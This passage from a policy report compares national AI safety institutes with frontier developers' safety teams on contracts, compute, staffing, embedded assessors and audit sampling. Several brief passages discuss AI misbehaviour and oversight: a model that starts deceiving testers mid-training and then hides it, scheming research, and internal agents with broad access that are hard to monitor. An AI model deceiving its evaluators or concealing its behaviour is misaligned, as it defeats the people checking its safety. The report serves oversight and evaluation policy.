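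Owning the work also makes it easier to repeat. One bidder for the automated red-teaming contract already had a free, open-source library and asked whether it could add the required features and publish the result instead of transferring the rights. IPA's *一般競争入札（総合評価落札方式）に関する質問及び回答（Q&A）* (2024) rejected this and said the IPA would own the new work and decide whether to publish it.

Japan is weaker on agents. In October 2025 IPA was still looking for a contractor to study AI agents and methods for evaluating them. An institute that buys such a study may not yet know exactly what to specify in an agentic test. The Japanese institute's 2026 comparison of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 suggests progress, but it is unclear who ran it, and therefore whether the institute could repeat it alone.

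Canada has skilled analysts, but grant holders in the CIFAR programme choose their own questions, so their grants do not show that the government could specify a test. Kenya can specify and check some tests in its own languages. The main thing it has not shown is that it can run them, and giving it direct access to a model in the next joint exercise would be a cheap way to find out whether it can.

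### When outsiders serve both sides

A testing firm may hesitate to criticise a developer that could become its customer. Governments also seek advice from AI companies. The Japanese task force includes companies that develop or provide AI systems, so some members are helping to improve a tool that could be used to judge their own products.

The same expert may work for both public bodies and companies. Sekine (2025), in *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*, lists positions at the Japanese institute and the National Institute of Informatics, technical advisory work for several companies, and two start-ups that Sekine founded. These roles are not evidence that commercial interests have affected any test.

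Such people are useful because they know how companies build AI systems and where those systems fail. Excluding them all could leave a small country with hardly any qualified testers. Governments can reduce the risk by requiring disclosure and making the final decisions themselves. The Japanese institute's secretariat approves the task force's members, and the IPA approves its meeting papers. The contractor must disclose its ownership, its directors and the affiliations of the staff who do the work.

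Those safeguards are only partial. The public can read the tool's code and the task force's main report, but only the IPA, the institute and related bodies can see the contractor's account of how it did the work. An outsider could therefore see that a test was lenient but not who had argued for it. In the British contract with Rethink Priorities, quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Independence from developers was not a separate criterion, though assessors may have considered it as part of quality.

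### When the contract ends

In June 2026 the British government gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its specialist security and programme support for the UK institute. DSIT (2026) said that the work required "immediate continuity" to maintain the programme's outputs. The institute has more than 100 technical staff but evidently could not take over the work at once. A smaller institute would probably have more trouble replacing a contractor.

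Short contracts can also be an expensive way to get skills that the institute loses when the contract ends. The £293,151 spent on 12 weeks of hacking tests in early 2024 would have paid for about 1.4 technical employees for a year, at the all-in cost of about $270,000 each implied by UK pay. The contractor may have supplied several people, so the two options would not have produced the same amount of work, but an employee would still have been there to test the next model.

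However, the institute had only about 30 researchers then and could not hire experienced hackers immediately. The contract let it begin testing while it recruited. It later built much harder hacking tests, so contracting early did not stop it from developing its own skills.

A small institute can keep more of the expertise it pays for by having an employee work alongside the contractor and run the finished test before the contract ends. The IPA's 2026 contract includes weekly meetings and requires the contractor to hand over all the materials it prepares. Both help, but employees learn much less from reading a contractor's notes than from doing the work themselves.

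### Shared software and shared mistakes

If most institutes use Inspect, British decisions about settings and scoring can affect results around the world, and a fault could affect all of those results in the same way. In the 2024 pilot, Singapore discovered its scoring problem because its result differed from the British and American ones. If all three teams had used the same faulty scoring program, they might have agreed on the wrong number.

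When South Korea and Singapore first tested the same agents with different software, their scores were far apart. Such gaps make it hard to compare models or know which result to trust. The UK government presented Inspect as a remedy in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, which promised a consistent approach to testing around the world.

Shared software also lets a small team take part without spending months building a framework. Anyone can inspect the code, correct it or add another scoring method, so users depend less on the British government than they would with a closed product. But the right to change the code is useful only to institutes with engineers who understand it.

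The best compromise is probably to use Inspect for the main runs and have one member repeat a small sample with separate scoring code. In a test with 350 attempts, a 10% sample would be 35. Japan's tool could be used for the repeat if its scoring code is independent of Inspect's.

### Developers' credits

Credits create a conflict of interest because the company under examination pays part of the cost. The company could reduce the credits after a critical report, or offer enough for quick tests but too little for the long attempts in which dangerous abilities appear. Credits for one company's models also can't be used to test a rival's, so they could influence which models an institute examines.

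A small institute could be especially vulnerable. If its budget were $5 million a year and it spent about $340,000 of that on computing, a developer could double the institute's computing by giving it credits worth about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory.

An institute that refuses credits still depends on the developer for permission to test an unreleased model, and must accept its limits on use. If the institute pays for access instead, public money goes to the company it is examining. Credits that give the developer no control over the tests or their publication can save public money for staff, whom a small institute usually finds harder to afford than tokens.

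An institute could use credits for trial runs and pay for the final runs itself. A set of short hacking tasks costs a few thousand dollars to run, which even a small institute could afford for its most important tests. Longer tasks on newer models cost far more, so the institute would have to set aside money for them before accepting credits. It should also publish the value of any credits and any conditions attached.

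## Comparisons with AI developers' own safety teams

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have far more money and computing power than any of the eight institutes. There is no confirmed count of safety staff at any of the three companies, and any count would depend heavily on who is included. Their clearest advantage is that they know how they trained a model, what its earlier versions did and how their own employees use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to show some of this information to outside assessors, but both can remove confidential details from what the assessors publish.

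### People and pay

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 5,000. Most of them presumably build, sell or support its products. If 2% of all employees worked on safety, Anthropic would have about as many safety staff as the UK institute has technical staff, and if 10% did, it would have about five times as many.

Anthropic lists several research teams whose work could count as safety. In the table, each definition includes everyone in the rows above it.

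| Definition of safety staff | Teams it adds | Their work |
|---|---|---|
| Testers of dangerous abilities | Frontier Red Team | Studying what models mean for hacking, biological risks and autonomous systems |
| All technical safety researchers | Alignment, Interpretability | Studying models' risks and inner workings |
| Researchers on AI's wider effects | Societal Impacts, Economic Research | Studying how people use AI and how it changes the economy |
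| Everyone who reduces risk | Safeguards, policy and security staff | Preventing misuse, dealing with governments, protecting company systems |

Suppose, for illustration, that the four rows added 40, 160, 50 and 250 people. Anthropic would have 40 safety staff by the narrowest definition and 500 by the widest. The second definition, which gives 200, is the fairest match for the UK institute's technical staff, who also do research on alignment. The institute has less need for some of the people in the last row, such as engineers who protect a closed model's parameters from theft, because it does not hold those parameters.

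*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company could form its team by recruiting people or by relabelling existing staff, so the promise may produce more headcounts without making them easier to compare.

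Pay is equally hard to compare. AI companies can pay far more than the UK institute, but there is no confirmed pay scale for safety staff at the three developers. Salary figures would also be incomplete, because AI companies often pay partly in shares, whose value can change. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026 and then fell towards $1 trillion. Shares worth $1 million at the end of that first day would be worth about $570,000 at a market value of $1 trillion.

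A government institute cannot offer shares, and its testers should not own any in the companies they test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the same condition for outside evaluators. A researcher who leaves a developer for an institute may therefore have to sell shares that could rise in value, as well as accept a lower salary.

### Computing for safety work

Anthropic has published one of the few measurements of how much computing a developer uses for safety. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development took about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

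A single week is a small sample. If the company started a large training run the following week and doubled its total research computing, the safety share would fall to 3% even if the safety teams did the same amount of work.

The share also depends on what counts as safety. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that the second stage of training teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, but also to be honest and harmless. Anthropic could count none, some or all of that stage as safety work. If 6% of computing went to pure safety research and another 20% to training with both purposes, the safety share could be anywhere from 6% to 26%.

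*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) discusses how to separate capabilities work from safety work if governments or companies want to limit the computing used to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would make the safety share zero. The paper proposes excluding narrow safety activities from the capabilities total, but prefers counting some harmless work as capabilities to letting companies relabel capabilities research as safety. A company that wanted to look responsible would have an incentive to count more of its work as safety.

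A developer devoting only 6% of a $1.33 billion annual research computing budget to safety would spend $80 million on it, as much as the UK institute's whole planned budget for 2026/27. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest developers, used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers.

This gap matters more for research than for testing finished models. Even the UK institute's hardest hacking test is cheap to run. In research, a developer's safety team can train many versions of a model with different data or methods and compare how they behave. An institute would need a large computing budget to do the same, even with open-weight models.

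### The institute's budget against Anthropic's revenue

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the American regulator before selling shares to the public. The amended filing gave third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so Anthropic took in as much as the UK institute's annual $80 million in a little over ten hours.

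One quarter's revenue is about 210 times the institute's annual budget and 850 times its three-month budget of $20 million. If the money promised in October raises the institute's budget to £90–100 million a year, the ratio for equal periods will fall to between 510 and 570 to 1.

None of these ratios measures the difference in safety spending. Anthropic's costs in the quarter exceeded its revenue, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, and much of the money went on computing, including $5 billion for short-term capacity. Future computing commitments came to $895.4 billion, but they cover many purposes besides safety, so they don't measure a safety budget either.

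Revenue can also change quickly while a safety team stays the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used an early revenue figure of $16.8 billion and calculated growth of 45% in three months. This does not imply that Anthropic's safety spending also grew by 45%. Anthropic had a safety team before it had any product to sell, when an estimate based on revenue would have put its safety spending at zero.

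A better estimate would add the cost of safety staff to the cost of the computing they use. With 200 safety staff at $1 million each and 6% of a $5 billion research computing bill, a developer would spend $500 million a year, about six times the UK institute's budget. With 40 staff at the same cost each and 1% of the bill, it would spend $90 million, slightly more than the institute's budget. Apart from the 6%, these inputs are assumptions, but they show that a narrower definition of safety could reduce the gap from sixfold to almost nothing.

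### What insiders can see

Developers' staff can examine three things that government testers usually cannot.

| Information | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Did the model see the test's solutions, or did training reward it for doing well on similar tests? |
| Unreleased models and checkpoints | When did a dangerous ability or habit first appear? |
| Internal use | What do the company's own AI agents do, and does anyone check them? |

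Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its loss trend, going back to GPT-3.5, in November 2026, and Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December. Kaplan says AI companies rarely share such data, although they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. An institute that received loss figures during training could start building harder tests months before the model was ready. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, so the institute could still be surprised by what the finished model can do.

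OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI named the British and American institutes among the organisations it worked with. It has allowed some outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, so governments are not entirely limited to finished products.

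A few checkpoints do not show everything that happened during training, though. A model might start deceiving its testers halfway through and then learn to hide it. Developers can go back through many checkpoints to find when the behaviour began and which training data or rewards might have caused it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* calls for third parties to assess whole training runs, and also covers Apollo's work on checkpoints from before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

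Developers may also use a powerful model internally without releasing it. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's report described the situation on 15 July, so it was already several weeks out of date when published. A test just before public release would come too late to examine such a model before its internal use, and might never happen if the model stays unreleased.

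Internal use creates its own risks because an agent that helps build the next model may have access to valuable code, large amounts of computing and the company's security systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does by itself and how well people oversee it. These figures come from the company's own records. Even after months of testing the same model in a sandbox, an institute might not know how many agents the company runs or what it allows them to do.

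### Assessors inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

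Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The company also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two develop ways to study models' behaviour and inner workings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

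| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | – |
| METR's review of several developers, February to March 2026 | Best internal models with their full written reasoning, facts about internal use | Developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
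| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Within an agreed scope for each assessor | OpenAI can redact and request delays |

A dash means no confirmed terms. In the 2025 review, METR marked where private evidence had influenced its conclusions. Developers provided full written reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is an important advance because even the UK institute has not always had it. Google DeepMind has no confirmed embedded assessor, though its parent company, Google, has promised to hire an outside auditor.

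A METR assessment from November shows the value and limits of this kind of access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders could measure the progress of released models but would have had much more trouble establishing its cause.

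METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

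The redactions are a particular problem for government institutes, because an institute that relies on the public version cannot check the reasoning behind it, however good its staff are. The stated reason for the redactions is to keep secrets from competitors, but government institutes do not sell AI models, so Anthropic could let officials read the full evidence in confidence. No such arrangement is confirmed between an embedded assessor and any of the eight institutes.

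### How large a checker must be

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, is not independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, but those terms do not remove the objections. Anthropic still has more than 800 employees for each of the six assessors.

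The case for larger assessment teams is strongest when dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's search for unauthorised access to outside systems covered about 481 million transcripts. If one transcript in a million recorded a dangerous action, an assessor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1% chance of finding an example. A 95% chance would require reading about 3 million, which would take AI reviewers and engineers to check the AI reviewers' work.

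A larger team can also follow more models at once and bring more kinds of expertise. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A team of only a few assessors may have nobody who knows enough about a particular training method to challenge the company's explanation.

Others compare AI evaluation with auditing, in which a small team checks the work of a much larger organisation. Amodei compares evaluators with bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. A few auditors can rerun selected tests, inspect records and interview the staff who made a decision, without having to repeat everything the company has done.

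Statistics support this view when problems are fairly common. If 1% of transcripts contain a violation, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That holds whether the company has 100,000 transcripts or 481 million. Testing a model also costs no more when more customers use it, so an evaluator need not grow whenever a developer's sales do.

A small audit team could also check some claims about computing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic describes computing as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An auditor could compare the company's total with its purchase contracts and electricity use. Checking the 6% for safety would be harder, because the auditor would have to determine the purpose of individual computing jobs.

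A small sample works only if the auditor can choose it from complete records, and Anthropic's own search missed some records. An auditor who drew 300 transcripts from an incomplete list would find no violations if they were all in the missing part. Auditors therefore have to check how the company keeps its records before relying on a sample. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

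Evaluators also need to be independent of the developers they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. A government institute can set stricter rules on where its staff work and what they own, but it often recruits from the same small group of specialists.

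Money makes an evaluator less reliant on any one company, but it does not guarantee independence. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is close to the UK institute's annual budget, but the commitments may cover several years. METR also disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators with deeper access will hold more valuable secrets, so even small ones will need good security staff.

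The comparison with auditing is weakest on authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers while METR needs Anthropic's continued consent. The UK institute and the US centre also lack such powers. A legal right to see internal models and choose samples could improve a small institute's checks more than dozens of extra engineers would, if it already had staff who could understand the records.

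The evidence favours a small, well-informed auditor for checking developers' safety claims, and a larger evaluator for finding dangers that the developers have missed. Even the larger evaluator can be much smaller than a developer. The UK institute built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with some outside help and a technical staff about 2% the size of Anthropic's workforce.
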